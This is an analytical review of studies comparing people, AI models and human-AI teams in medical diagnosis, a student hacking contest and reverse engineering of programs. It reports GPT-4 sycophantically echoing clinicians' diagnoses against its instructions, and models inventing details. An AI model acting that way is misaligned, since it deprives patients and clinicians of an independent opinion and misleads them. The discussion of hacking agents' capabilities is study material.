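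The redesigned trial provides even less information. It reports a p-value of 0.20 for GPT-4 alone, without a confidence interval, and doesn't identify the comparison group. If that was the second-opinion group, the p-value implies an interval of roughly −3 to 13 points around GPT-4's 5-point lead. But the surrounding text compares each result with the unassisted clinicians, so they may be the comparison group instead. The researchers sized the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the two workflows, not to compare either with the AI alone.

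Complementarity is a still stronger claim. It requires clinicians with GPT-4 to outscore GPT-4 alone, and on average neither group did. Everett and colleagues say so in their discussion, although their abstract mentions the potential of collaborative AI to "complement clinician expertise". *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second opinions in medicine, likewise notes that neither trial showed clinicians with GPT-4 outperforming GPT-4 alone.

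Clinicians could also match a model's average score by copying it, or by correcting some of its mistakes while adding as many of their own. In the second-opinion group, clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted GPT-4. Clinicians also caught some of GPT-4's errors. One pointed out that a patient whom GPT-4 had described as feverish had a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and GPT-4 withdrew the claim.

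To beat a good model, people have to reject its advice mainly when it is wrong, and features that build trust can make this harder. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly unaided and 82.6% with a language model. A supporting citation raised how often they adopted correct advice from 34% to 77%, but it also cut how often they resisted incorrect advice from 92% to 35%.

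### When the model sees the clinician's answer

The order of the two opinions made little clear difference to the total score. Clinicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 3.0 points higher, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. But they scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the grid that would most directly affect a patient.

One possible reason is that GPT-4's opinion was less independent when it answered after the clinician. The facilitator noticed in the transcripts that its analysis often resembled what the clinician had just typed, even though the system prompt instructed it to analyze the case before considering the clinician's answers. The researchers then checked 29 cases from each group. When GPT-4 had seen the clinician's answers, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not seen them,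 only 3% of its lists contained all three diagnoses from a clinician who had worked on the same vignette. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

The researchers devised this check after the trial, applied it to only two of the six vignettes, and used another language model to do the matching. Even so, the difference in diagnoses, about 14 cases against 1, is hard to explain by chance. Everett and colleagues link it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train models on human approval.

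A model gives a poor second opinion when it repeats the clinician's diagnoses. GPT-4 could list five diagnoses, so if three repeated the clinician's, only two were left for ideas the clinician had missed. The clinician might also take the agreement as independent confirmation. Complementarity depends on people and models making different mistakes, and a model that adopts the clinician's view will tend to share the clinician's mistakes. An obvious remedy is to send the case to the model in a separate conversation and reveal the clinician's answers only after the model has given its own.

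Clinicians may be swayed by the model too. Everett and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's analysis was more persuasive when clinicians read it before forming a view, but they did not measure this. The first-opinion group scored 85%, about what one would expect if its clinicians mostly followed GPT-4, which scored 87%. Following it worked well on these cases, but would offer patients little protection when GPT-4 was wrong.

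### A newer model on the same cases

The physicians in the management trial matched a model that earned less than half the available points. Five months after that trial ended, OpenAI released o1-preview. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested it on the cases from both earlier trials and published the final version of their study in *Science* as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

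On the five management cases, o1-preview scored a median of 89%. The medians from the original trial were 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without it. The researchers estimated that o1-preview scored 41.9 points higher than physicians with GPT-4 (interval 31.8 to 52.0). Its lead over assisted physicians on the six diagnostic cases was smaller and uncertain.

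In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same prompt that GPT-4 had received in the management trial. Two new physician graders scored o1-preview's answers, and the researchers compared these scores with the existing ones. The original graders had marked GPT-4's answers mixed in with the physicians' answers, without knowing which were which. More generous grading by the new graders could therefore account for some of o1-preview's lead.

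Longer answers could also explain some of o1-preview's 42-point advantage, but probably not most of it. In the management trial, each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. At that rate, o1-preview would have needed about 14,000 extra characters per case, or several pages of text, to gain 42 points from length alone.

A newer model working alone outscored physicians using an older one by 42 points, so this gap is not a shortfall as defined earlier. Physicians with o1-preview might have scored close to 89%, or they might have ignored much of its output. Brodeur and colleagues call for studies of how clinicians work with such systems.

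In the study's comparison on real emergency patients, o1's lead over two physicians shrank as the notes grew fuller. At triage, o1 was about 12 and 17 percentage points ahead of them. By admission to a ward, it gave the right or nearly right diagnosis in 81.6% of cases, compared with 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians. The differences were statistically significant at triage and at the emergency physician's assessment, but not at admission.

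### Trials with no score for the AI alone

Some of the most realistic trials of AI assistance compare people with and without it but don't test the AI alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, worked with or without GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. It read their notes automatically and flagged problems in green, yellow or red. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.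 Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5%, and the experts considered their response justified in just 28.4%. This suggests that they left good advice unused, but it doesn't show how patients would have fared if GPT-4o had made the decisions. Letting it do so would have been hard to justify, but experts could have graded treatment plans that it wrote from the same notes.

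The cardiology trial by O'Sullivan and colleagues did not score the AI alone. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with the help of AMIE, which Google had by then rebuilt on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Specialists who did not know which assessment was which preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones. The researchers argue that cardiologists overseeing AMIE usually catch its fabrications. The cardiologists reported likely significant fabrications in 6.5% of cases, but that count leaves out any they failed to notice. AMIE had filled in the same assessment form for every patient, so the specialists could have graded its forms too. They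 compared only the cardiologists' forms, so the trial does not show whether the cardiologists improved on AMIE's work or made it worse.

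## A student hacking competition scored for both people and agents

In the clinical trials, the language model gave advice and a clinician wrote the answer. Hacking challenges mostly involve reading files, writing code and running commands, all of which an agent can do itself. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared students at a live event, who could consult a chat assistant, with agents built on the same models that worked alone on the same challenges. Only one human team scored higher than the best agent.

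### The contest and its players

TribeCTF 2025 was a 24-hour capture-the-flag exercise at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. It drew 95 people, some from as far as Arizona. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges with help from a security firm, so the models could not have learned the solutions in training. Most of the challenges were slightly harder than those in a typical university contest. The nine easy ones were worth 300 points each, the six medium ones 500 and the two hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700.

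The challenges covered cryptography, forensics (recovering evidence from files), web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code), and a mixed group that included coding and hardware.

Forty-one of the players joined the study, and 34 of them were undergraduates. Seventeen had never entered such a contest. The researchers classed 22 as having little or no security knowledge and only three as experts, based on the players' ratings of themselves.

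The researchers gave these players CTFriend, a chat assistant that offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. It could search a library of reference documents. The researchers designed it to help with challenges, not to solve them by itself. Typically, the assistant proposed a command or wrote a script, and the player ran it and pasted back the result.

### How the agents scored

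Tang and colleagues tested four agents with the same three models, for a total of twelve configurations. One agent was a proprietary security agent whose developers had done well in a contest for AI systems, and another was Claude Code. The other two, the NYU agent and the Cybench agent, came from academic research on hacking contests. Each configuration had up to three attempts at every challenge, with a spending limit on each attempt. For Sonnet 4.5, the limits were $3, $5 and $10.

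| Agent | With Sonnet 4.5 | With Opus 4.1 | With Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 4,900 | 4,300 | 1,100 |
| Claude Code | 4,600 | 3,500 | 1,100 |
| NYU agent | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Cybench agent | 900 | 600 | 300 |

These scores follow from the number of easy, medium and hard challenges that each configuration solved. (The paper's text credits the NYU agent with up to 4,300 points, but its solved challenges add up to 3,000.)

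The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 of the 17 challenges, and its 4,900 points would have put it second among the human teams. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have shared third place with a human team, and the proprietary agent with Opus 4.1 would have come fifth.

The best agent's run cost about $95 in model usage fees. Tang and colleagues put its running time at roughly four hours, but their averages per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours. The shorter figure may leave out time the agent spent on challenges it never solved. Both figures are well under the 24 hours the human teams had.

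Even the best agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 when it ran on a weak model, Haiku 3.5. On average, the four agents solved about eight challenges with Sonnet 4.5, six with Opus 4.1 and two or three with Haiku 3.5.

The scaffold, the software around the model, mattered nearly as much when the model was good. With Sonnet 4.5, scores ranged from 900 to 4,900 depending on the scaffold. The two strongest agents could type commands directly and install whatever tools they needed, while the two academic agents were limited to a narrower set of tools. The NYU agent, for instance, solved neither web challenge, largely because its network tool could not hold an interactive session with a website.

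### Where people did better

The published solve rates imply that about 43 human teams competed. They solved an average of 4.3 challenges, compared with 5.6 for the twelve agent configurations. The typical agent was therefore modestly ahead of the typical team, and only a few strong configurations had a large lead.

| Category | Challenges | Average solve rate, human teams | Average solve rate, all agents | Solved by the best agent |
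|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 3 | 47% | 50% | 3 |
| Forensics | 4 | 33% | 44% | 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 20% | 17% | 2 |
| Web | 2 | 7% | 21% | 2 |
| Other | 5 | 17% | 28% | 2 |

Reverse engineering was the only category in which human teams had the higher average. Tang and colleagues give the teams' lead as 10.47 percentage points, but that figure is the sum of the differences on three challenges. The average lead is about 3.5 points, and two more successes among the agents' 36 results would have put the agents ahead. The proprietary agent and Claude Code each solved two of the three challenges with Sonnet 4.5, so the agents' low average comes from the weaker configurations. Three challenges are too few to show whether people are better at reverse engineering. Other researchers have tested that question by giving analysts and agents the same programs.

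Differences on individual challenges were sometimes much larger. For example, 63% of human teams solved one cryptography challenge, compared with a third of the agents. On a challenge in the mixed group, 92% of the agents succeeded, compared with 44% of the teams.

Tang and colleagues take such mismatches as a sign that people and agents have complementary strengths. The best agent solved every challenge that any of the other eleven configurations solved, so running all twelve would not have solved any more. Human teams solved two challenges that no agent did, but only one team solved each. Nobody solved the remaining three. This leaves a little room for a person to add to the best agent's score.

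### From planned cooperation to delegation

To see how the players used the assistant, Tang and colleagues collected 2,299 messages from 168 conversations with 38 participants. One researcher labelled them, for example by whether a player had handed over a whole challenge or asked for help with a single step. The same researcher relabelled 50 conversations three weeks later to check for consistency. Relabelling catches careless mistakes, but a second person might still have read the conversations differently.

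In a survey before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and about 60% expected to refine solutions with it or ask it to check their ideas. During the contest, they most commonly delegated to the AI, at a typical rate of 38%, while refining, checking and rejecting suggestions averaged 16%. Participants most often pasted in the entire challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

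Only the lower-scoring teams and people with less experience of AI delegated larger and larger tasks as the contest went on. Early on, they asked which command would produce a particular result, and later they asked what to try next. The paper's abstract describes this shift as if it applied to teams in general, but high-scoring teams did the opposite. They handed over whole challenges at the start, perhaps to collect the easy points quickly, and then broke the harder ones into smaller pieces.

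Most participants had also said that they preferred to understand code before running it. But when the assistant suggested a command or script, players took a median of 23 seconds to reply with the output. When it proposed a next step, players who simply approved took a median of 14 seconds. The challenge author reviewed some of the conversations and concluded that these players were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer, without appearing to assess the steps themselves.

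Tang and colleagues report that participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after reviewing them. This seems to be the rate for a typical participant, because the overall counts are 23 rejections out of 520 suggested commands and scripts, or about 4%. Both rates are low, but the conversations would not show when a player silently decided against running something. Running a command to see what happens can be sensible in a contest, where a failure only wastes time, but it could do real damage on a company's live server.

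### Skilled users, novices and dead ends

Participants with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, while novices succeeded in 27%. The experienced group used recognised prompting techniques more often, such as working through a problem in steps, and ran into fewer AI errors. Novices accounted for 91% of the model's safety refusals. One novice was refused after asking for a target's social security number.

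Better prompting probably explains part of the gap between 62% and 27%, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The rates leave out 221 tasks with an unclear outcome, about a third of the total. The researchers also measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so the experienced group had more practice at security challenges too. And a "task" could be a whole challenge or one small step, so someone who divides a problem into small steps will tend to have a higher success rate per task, even without finding more flags.

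Tang and colleagues noticed a habit among the lowest-scoring teams that they call "answer shopping". A player would paste in a challenge, get an unsuccessful answer, and ask for the whole solution again without adding anything. After delegating a full challenge to the AI, these teams tried to delegate the same challenge again 23% of the time.

Repeated attempts can help in a hacking contest, and the agents had up to three. But the answer shoppers stayed in the same conversation, where the failed answer remained in the model's context and the model was likely to build on it. Starting a new conversation would have made a different approach more likely.

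The evidence that answer shopping failed more often is unclear. The main text reports 13% as its success rate, well below the novices' 27%, but an appendix defines the same 13% as its failure rate. Tang and colleagues compare the habit to playing a slot machine, because a small effort occasionally brings a large reward. They inferred this from the pattern of messages and did not ask players why they kept trying.

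Other players got stuck by following one bad idea for too long. They gave the assistant too little information at the start, then spent many messages repairing an approach that could never have worked. Agents also stuck with bad ideas. On one coding challenge, Claude Code misunderstood the problem and kept rewriting the same faulty solution until it ran out of time.

Players with more security knowledge could steer the assistant away from these dead ends. They told it what they suspected and what they had already observed, and chose which results to show it. One high-scoring team pointed out that a server's replies seemed to be deliberately delayed, which the assistant couldn't have noticed without the team's help.

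Some players who knew little about security still used the assistant well. One participant with no security background asked it to explain unfamiliar ideas, then used those explanations in later requests. They solved several challenges and finished with the second-highest score among people with no experience. Among participants with little security knowledge but plenty of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those who had neither, 85% solved at most one challenge.

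Participants were less impressed with the AI after the contest than before. They complained about flawed reasoning, invented details and code that didn't work, though 44% still planned to use AI for security work. Some of these complaints were justified, since the labelled conversations contain 214 logical errors and 182 fabrications. But agents using the same models solved many of the challenges.

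### Whether the players were the bottleneck

Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context were the main limit on what people achieved with the AI, and that agents avoided this by directing themselves. Goh and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for the physicians' results with GPT-4. The message logs make the explanation more plausible here, but the contest was not set up to test it.

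The agents and the players had access to the same three models and the same description of each challenge. But a player could choose Haiku 3.5, which was much weaker than the others. Players were also free to use other AI platforms, according to William & Mary's *Code, Crack, Conquer* (2025), and CTFriend's logs would not include those conversations.

The difference in tools was much greater. The agents ran their own commands, while most players had to carry commands and results back and forth by hand. In 407 messages, players did little more than paste in a program's output. Better prompting would not have removed that work. A fairer test would have given some players an agent that could run commands itself and compared their results with those of the agent alone.

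The Cybench agent's result also shows that human prompting wasn't the whole problem. The agent ran on Sonnet 4.5, wrote its own prompts and chose its own actions, but it solved only three challenges, fewer than the average human team.

Second place was also the best result among twelve configurations, and picking the best one afterwards tends to favour whichever was lucky on the day. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the result, because the same two agents took the top four places among the configurations and did better with Sonnet 4.5 than with Opus 4.1. The winning human team was likewise the best of about 43. Exact ranks mean little, since a single easy challenge separated the best agent from Claude Code.

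The best agent's developers ran it themselves on their own powerful server. Tang and colleagues say the agents ran in parallel with the contest, but they approached these developers after a different competition in November 2025. William & Mary's *TribeCTF 2024* lists the 2025 contest as planned for October, so the agent probably placed second in a later run. If players had posted solutions online by then, an agent with internet access could have found them. There is no sign that this happened, but running the agent during the contest would have ruled it out.

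A more basic problem is that the human scoreboard does not isolate people who used the assistant. The study had 41 participants but the scoreboard has 43 teams, so it must include many players from outside the study. Tang and colleagues do not report separate team scores for people with and without the assistant, and no group had to work without AI. The contest therefore shows a gap between agents and human teams, but it does not measure how much AI helped people or how far people using the same AI fell short of the agents.

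Most of the participants were not experts either. A professional security team might have written better prompts, spotted dead ends sooner and solved more without any AI, so it is hard to predict how far the team would have trailed the best agent. The physician trials are more informative about experts because they tested people in their own profession.

One human team beat all twelve configurations, with a score between 4,900 and 5,700. It's unclear from the results how much that team relied on AI, so its win could show the value of human skill, good collaboration or both. The win also doesn't mark a lasting limit for agents. In November 2025, the agent described in *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) won a live university contest against human teams. The models in Tang and colleagues' study are also well out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues,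 2026) found that agents available by April 2026 helped novices much more than the language models of 2025 had.

### Agents with occasional human help

Tang and colleagues propose keeping people involved through "pair hacking", in which an agent works by itself while a person watches and steps in occasionally, for example to give a hint, install a missing tool or tell the agent to abandon an approach. In the contest, most players had to take part in every step. With pair hacking, they can save their attention for the moments when the agent is stuck.

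The proprietary agent already had such a mode. Tang and colleagues asked its developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with human help. The developers solved two more, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700 and put the agent ahead of every human team.

One of the two was a reverse-engineering challenge. The agent had used up its budget trying to open a program that needed a graphical display, which its test environment didn't have. A person experienced in reverse engineering told it to examine the program without running it. The person then supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and later prompted the agent to read more of the code, but the agent did the rest of the work itself.

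On these scores, the person and agent together beat both the agent alone and the best human team, which fits the definition of complementarity. But the test strongly favoured that result, because the developers stepped in only on challenges the agent had already failed, so their help could raise the score but never lower it. The agent also got extra time on those challenges, and nobody checked whether another attempt without help would have solved them. Two solved challenges are also very little evidence for a general way of working.

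Some of the help also made up for faults in the agent's setup. A better test environment would have had a display, and a different firewall setting would have let the agent download the file itself. Telling the agent to stop trying to run the program was a clearer case of human judgement, because the agent had failed to recognise a dead end.

Evidence from a separate contest is also thin but points to the same conclusion. In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) report that three teams combining agents with human steering solved an average of 7.7 challenges, compared with 5.5 for two teams using agents alone and 2.7 for 17 teams that directed a model by hand. The teams chose their own approach, so the strongest ones may have preferred to combine agents with human steering.

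## Reverse engineering of the same programs by analysts and by agents

Two linked studies compare people and agents at reverse engineering more closely than the student hacking contest could. In one, 48 analysts examined two programs, with AI help on one of them, and in the other, agents examined the same programs. The strongest agents understood the programs about as well as the ten best analysts, in a fraction of the time. But the analysts' help came from much older models, so the studies don't measure how far analysts with AI help fall short of an agent running on the same model.

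### Why defenders take programs apart

Reverse engineering means recovering what a program does from its machine code alone. Programmers write source code, which contains names and comments that explain what each part is for. Most of these are lost when a compiler translates the source code into machine code that a computer can run. Analysts usually start with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something resembling source code. The result is readable but lacks most of the original names and comments. In one of the two programs, for instance, the decompiler labelled a function that decrypts data "sub_2609" and called its variables v4, v5 and v6.

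Defenders need reverse engineering because criminals don't publish the source code of their malware. An analyst who wants to know what a malicious program steals, or how to undo the damage, has to work from the machine code. Many companies also depend on commercial software and devices whose makers keep the source code private. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.5% of the flaws in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities come from vendors that don't release source code.

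### Analysts with and without AI help

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. The experts had an average of six years' experience and the novices two. Each participant analysed both programs in random order, with AI help on one of them, chosen at random. The researchers recorded over 109 hours of work.

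One program, RPC, is a server that accepts commands through its own protocol. The other, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager. Each has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code, and each contains deliberate weaknesses that let an attacker read a protected file. In RPC, for example, the key that protects the administrator's password depends on the time, which makes it easy to guess. The analysts had to explain in writing how an attacker could read the file. They could read the code in IDA Pro, a widely used decompiler, but could not run the program.

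Analysts got AI help through a plug-in for IDA Pro. They could right-click a function and ask a language model to summarise it, suggest names, identify a known algorithm or look for vulnerabilities. They could also use a chat box. The default model was GPT-4o, and analysts could choose from four others released around the same time.

Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. Seven points were for specific insights, such as naming an encryption algorithm or spotting a weakness, and the eighth was for a fully correct solution. The main measure, the understanding rate, was this score divided by the minutes spent. An analyst who earns 6 points in an hour has the same rate, 0.1, as one who earns 2 points in 20 minutes and stops. The rate can therefore rise without anybody understanding the program better.

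Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it. Basque and colleagues calculate the improvement as 98%, presumably from the unrounded figures. With AI, the novices' rate was not significantly different from the experts' average of about 0.08. This doesn't show that the two groups were equal, as with the physicians who "matched" GPT-4.

Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would make the improvement much smaller. That figure is probably an average over all the novices' sessions, including those with AI, because the scores printed beside it (3.12 for novices and 4.79 for experts) match the averages over all sessions, even though they are supposed to come from sessions without AI. If 0.06 is an overall average, then 0.04 is the right baseline and the 98% improvement is correct. The paper doesn't give separate scores for sessions with and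 without AI, so it is unclear how much of the novices' gain was better understanding and how much was speed.

### Experts gained little

The experts' understanding rate rose only marginally with AI, and the change was not statistically significant. The researchers don't report its size or a confidence interval. With 24 experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also report no test of whether novices gained more than experts. This matters because a gain can be significant in one group and not in another even when the true gains are similar. AI may plausibly help novices more, but the evidence for this is weaker than the headline figures make it seem.

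The experts queried the AI nearly as often as the novices did, with 728 queries to the novices' 789, according to conference slides by Basque and colleagues. The experts also had room to improve, averaging less than 5 points out of 8. At least 20 of the 24 experts agreed that the AI let them understand functions faster, since 44 of all 48 participants agreed.

Experts with AI got through some standard algorithms, such as a common method of encoding data as text, up to 2.4 times as fast as experts without it. But on two functions with custom logic, the experts with AI took more than three times as long. EURECOM's plain-language account, *Decompiling the synergy how humans and AI team up in reverse engineering* (2025), suggests that experts used the time they had saved to work on the harder code. The recorded times could also mean that the AI's answers about the custom functions were confusing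 or wrong and slowed the experts down.

The AI did the most harm when analysts asked it to find vulnerabilities. Three people reported a nonexistent buffer overflow in RPC, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. The AI had suggested it to all three. They spent more than twice the average time on the relevant functions and submitted a wrong solution early. EURECOM adds that experts were among those most affected by such false leads.

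Analysts who used the vulnerability feature more also tended to have lower scores. This is weak evidence that the feature lowered them, because analysts made only 34 such requests in total and may have turned to it when they were already lost. Nor did AI make mistakes more common overall. Of the 96 written explanations, 20 described something that was wrong or didn't exist, and these were split evenly between sessions with and without AI. (EURECOM's account blames the AI for false leads in about 20% of sessions, which appears to be a misreading of this figure.)

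In the AI sessions, the ten analysts with the highest understanding rates averaged 29 queries to the AI, and the ten with the lowest averaged 37. Nine of the top ten usually asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it. Basque and colleagues recommend this habit, but it may be more a result of skill than a cause of success, because an analyst who quickly understands a function has little reason to come back and ask again.

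### Agents on the same two programs

A team with some of the same researchers then gave RPC and Secrets to agents. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, each operating IDA Pro through the same 61 tools. Like the analysts, the agents could read the code but not run it. The prompt described the task and suggested no strategy. Each model attempted each program five times, and its score is the average of the five attempts.

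The researchers scored the agents on the same seven insights but left out the eighth point. There were too many explanations to mark by hand, so another language model, GPT-5.1, graded them. It agreed with the consensus of three human graders on 94.5% of the 200 judgements checked. At that rate, it would misjudge an average of about 0.4 of the seven insights per explanation, though errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

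Doria and colleagues ranked the 48 analysts on each program by understanding rate. They then compared the top ten analysts' scores with the agents' scores, without accounting for time.

| Who analysed the program | RPC (out of 7) | Secrets (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten analysts | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 analysts | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten analysts | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
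| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored about the same as the top ten analysts on RPC and at least half a point higher on Secrets. To check that these results were not just luck, Doria and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, a one-sided version of an equivalence test. They used it to check whether the data rule out the agent being worse than people by more than a set margin, in this case one point. An agent passes if the lower confidence bound on the difference, agent minus people, is above −1.

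Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 0.1 points below the top analysts on RPC. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the lower bound at about −0.6, so the model passes. All three models passed on both programs, even after a correction for the large number of tests.

One point is a fairly generous margin on a seven-point scale, and the points aren't equally important. An agent would lose one point for missing the guessable key in RPC and one point for failing to name a compression method, though a defender looking for flaws would care much more about the key. The scoring may also favour agents, as the physicians' grid may have favoured GPT-4, because an analyst who recognised a standard algorithm might not bother to name it.

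The agents were also much faster. The three strongest took an average of 10.5 minutes on RPC and 11.1 minutes on Secrets, compared with 75.0 and 46.6 minutes for the top ten analysts, which makes the agents 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast. The top analysts were slower on RPC than the average for all 48 participants, which was about 68 minutes. The agents were a little over six times as fast as the average participant on both programs.

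### The weaker models

Doria and colleagues also tested the leading commercial models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as a group. On Secrets, the group averaged 5.07, and its lower bound of −0.92 only just cleared the margin. On RPC, it averaged 5.20, 1.5 points below the top analysts, and failed the test with a lower bound of −2.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, caused the failure by scoring 2.2; the other two averaged 6.7, the same as the top ten analysts. The group result is a poor guide to what the best agents could do, but a useful warning for a company that plans to deploy whichever well-known model it already pays for.

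Some of the smaller models barely used their tools. In about 70% of the 17 attempts that scored zero, the model made no more than two meaningful tool calls before writing a full explanation of the program. All of these attempts came from models with downloadable weights. Such models matter to defenders because an organisation can run them on its own computers without sending sensitive files to an outside company. Kimi K3 also has downloadable weights, but it needs much more powerful hardware than most organisations have.

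Some of these models did much better with a different setup. When Gemma 4 received the whole decompiled program in its prompt, so that it did not have to look for anything, its score on RPC rose from 3.2 to 6.8. With the output of another decompiler, Ghidra, it reached 7.0, and both versions passed the non-inferiority test. Gemma 4 could evidently understand the code but was bad at navigating it with the tools. The choice of scaffold had also made a large difference in the hacking contest. For the leading commercial models as a group, full access to the decompiled code made no significant difference.

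### Who the top ten analysts were

The human scores of 6.7 and 5.5 seem to mix sessions with and without AI. Each of the 48 analysts had AI help on one program and none on the other, so about half of the sessions on each program were assisted. Doria and colleagues divide the analysts on each program into groups of 10, 28 and 10, which total 48. If they had used only the unassisted sessions, they would have had about 24 analysts per program.

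Yet in their discussion of limitations, they describe the ten people whose working habits they compared with the agents' as the ten strongest "unassisted" participants. They may have chosen a different ten for that part of the study, but they introduce them as the same group. Unless they publish how many of the ten had AI help, the scores can't be treated as those of people working alone (H) or of people working with AI (T).

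This means that the two papers can't be combined into a table of H, T and A like those for the physician trials, but it doesn't undermine the finding that three agents kept up with strong analysts. If some of those analysts had help from AI, the agents matched a tougher standard. The way the researchers chose the top ten also favours the analysts, because people who happened to do well on a particular program were more likely to be picked.

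### The missing same-AI comparison

Even a clean split of the human scores would not measure the shortfall, because the analysts and the agents had different models and tools. Most of the models that the analysts could choose, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, while the agents that matched the analysts ran on models from 2026. The plug-in's built-in features sent the model one function at a time, whereas an agent could open any part of the program and choose what to examine next. An analyst with GPT-5.5 Pro in the same plug-in might have done much better than one with GPT-4o, but might still have done worse than GPT-5.5 Pro with its tools.

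The analysts may also have had no shortfall at all. Llama 3.3 70B, released the same year as GPT-4o, scored 0.0 and 2.0 as an agent, far below the average analyst. If GPT-4o would have done equally badly, experts had little to gain from following it more closely, and their negligible improvement reflects the model's limits more than how they used it. But a model's age is an unreliable guide to its ability. *Reveree* (2026), which evaluated nine newer models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, found that larger or more recent models were not reliably stronger.

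Running GPT-4o as an agent on RPC and Secrets would largely settle the question and would take far less effort than recruiting analysts. Giving the current agents to a new group of analysts would take more work but be more useful, because it would show whether experts still gain so little when the AI is as good as they are.

### From small programs to large ones

RPC and Secrets are a narrow base for conclusions about reverse engineering. They contain none of the tricks that malware authors use to disguise their code, and nobody could run them to test a theory, as analysts normally would. In a survey after the study, most participants agreed that the programs were representative of real software, but both are much smaller than most of it.

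The programs' source code was also public before some of the models finished training. The scoring scheme and the analysts' explanations were not, so a model could not have memorised the answers directly, but it might have recognised the programs. Spence and colleagues show how much recognition can matter. They changed about 200 lines of a well-known public compression program and compiled eight versions, and GPT-5.5 could fully reverse-engineer all eight for about $3 each. When they wrote a realistic compression program from scratch, the model succeeded on only three of eight.

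On other programs, experts have beaten agents. In *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three experienced reverse engineers analysed 48 small encryption programs without AI. They scored 92 out of 100, while GPT-5.4, the best of eight models, scored 64. The comparison understates the experts' lead on equal tasks, because they worked on only the hardest version of each program, while the model's average includes easier versions and counts the best of three attempts. But the experts had two hours per program and could search online, while the agent had to stop after 30 rounds of tool use. A larger budget might have narrowed the gap, although Chen and colleagues report that models rarely succeeded beyond a set limit on the amount of text processed.

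It is also unclear whether the agents' way of working would suit larger programs. On RPC, the analysts moved mostly between functions that call each other, and about 86% of their views were of functions they had already seen, compared with 8% for the strongest agents. These agents jumped around the program, read nearly everything once and relied on having it all in view. Doria and colleagues call this "greedy fetching".

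A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The strongest agents used less than 6% of theirs on the two small programs. To see how often a whole program would fit, the researchers decompiled 4,000 real ones. Even the largest context windows were too small for 1.9% of the programs that come with Linux and 39.1% of the Windows applications. But agents don't always need to read a whole program. When the researchers gave them the original source code, which is easier to understand than decompiled code, the three strongest agents opened 65% of the functions in RPC instead of 89% and understood the program just as well.

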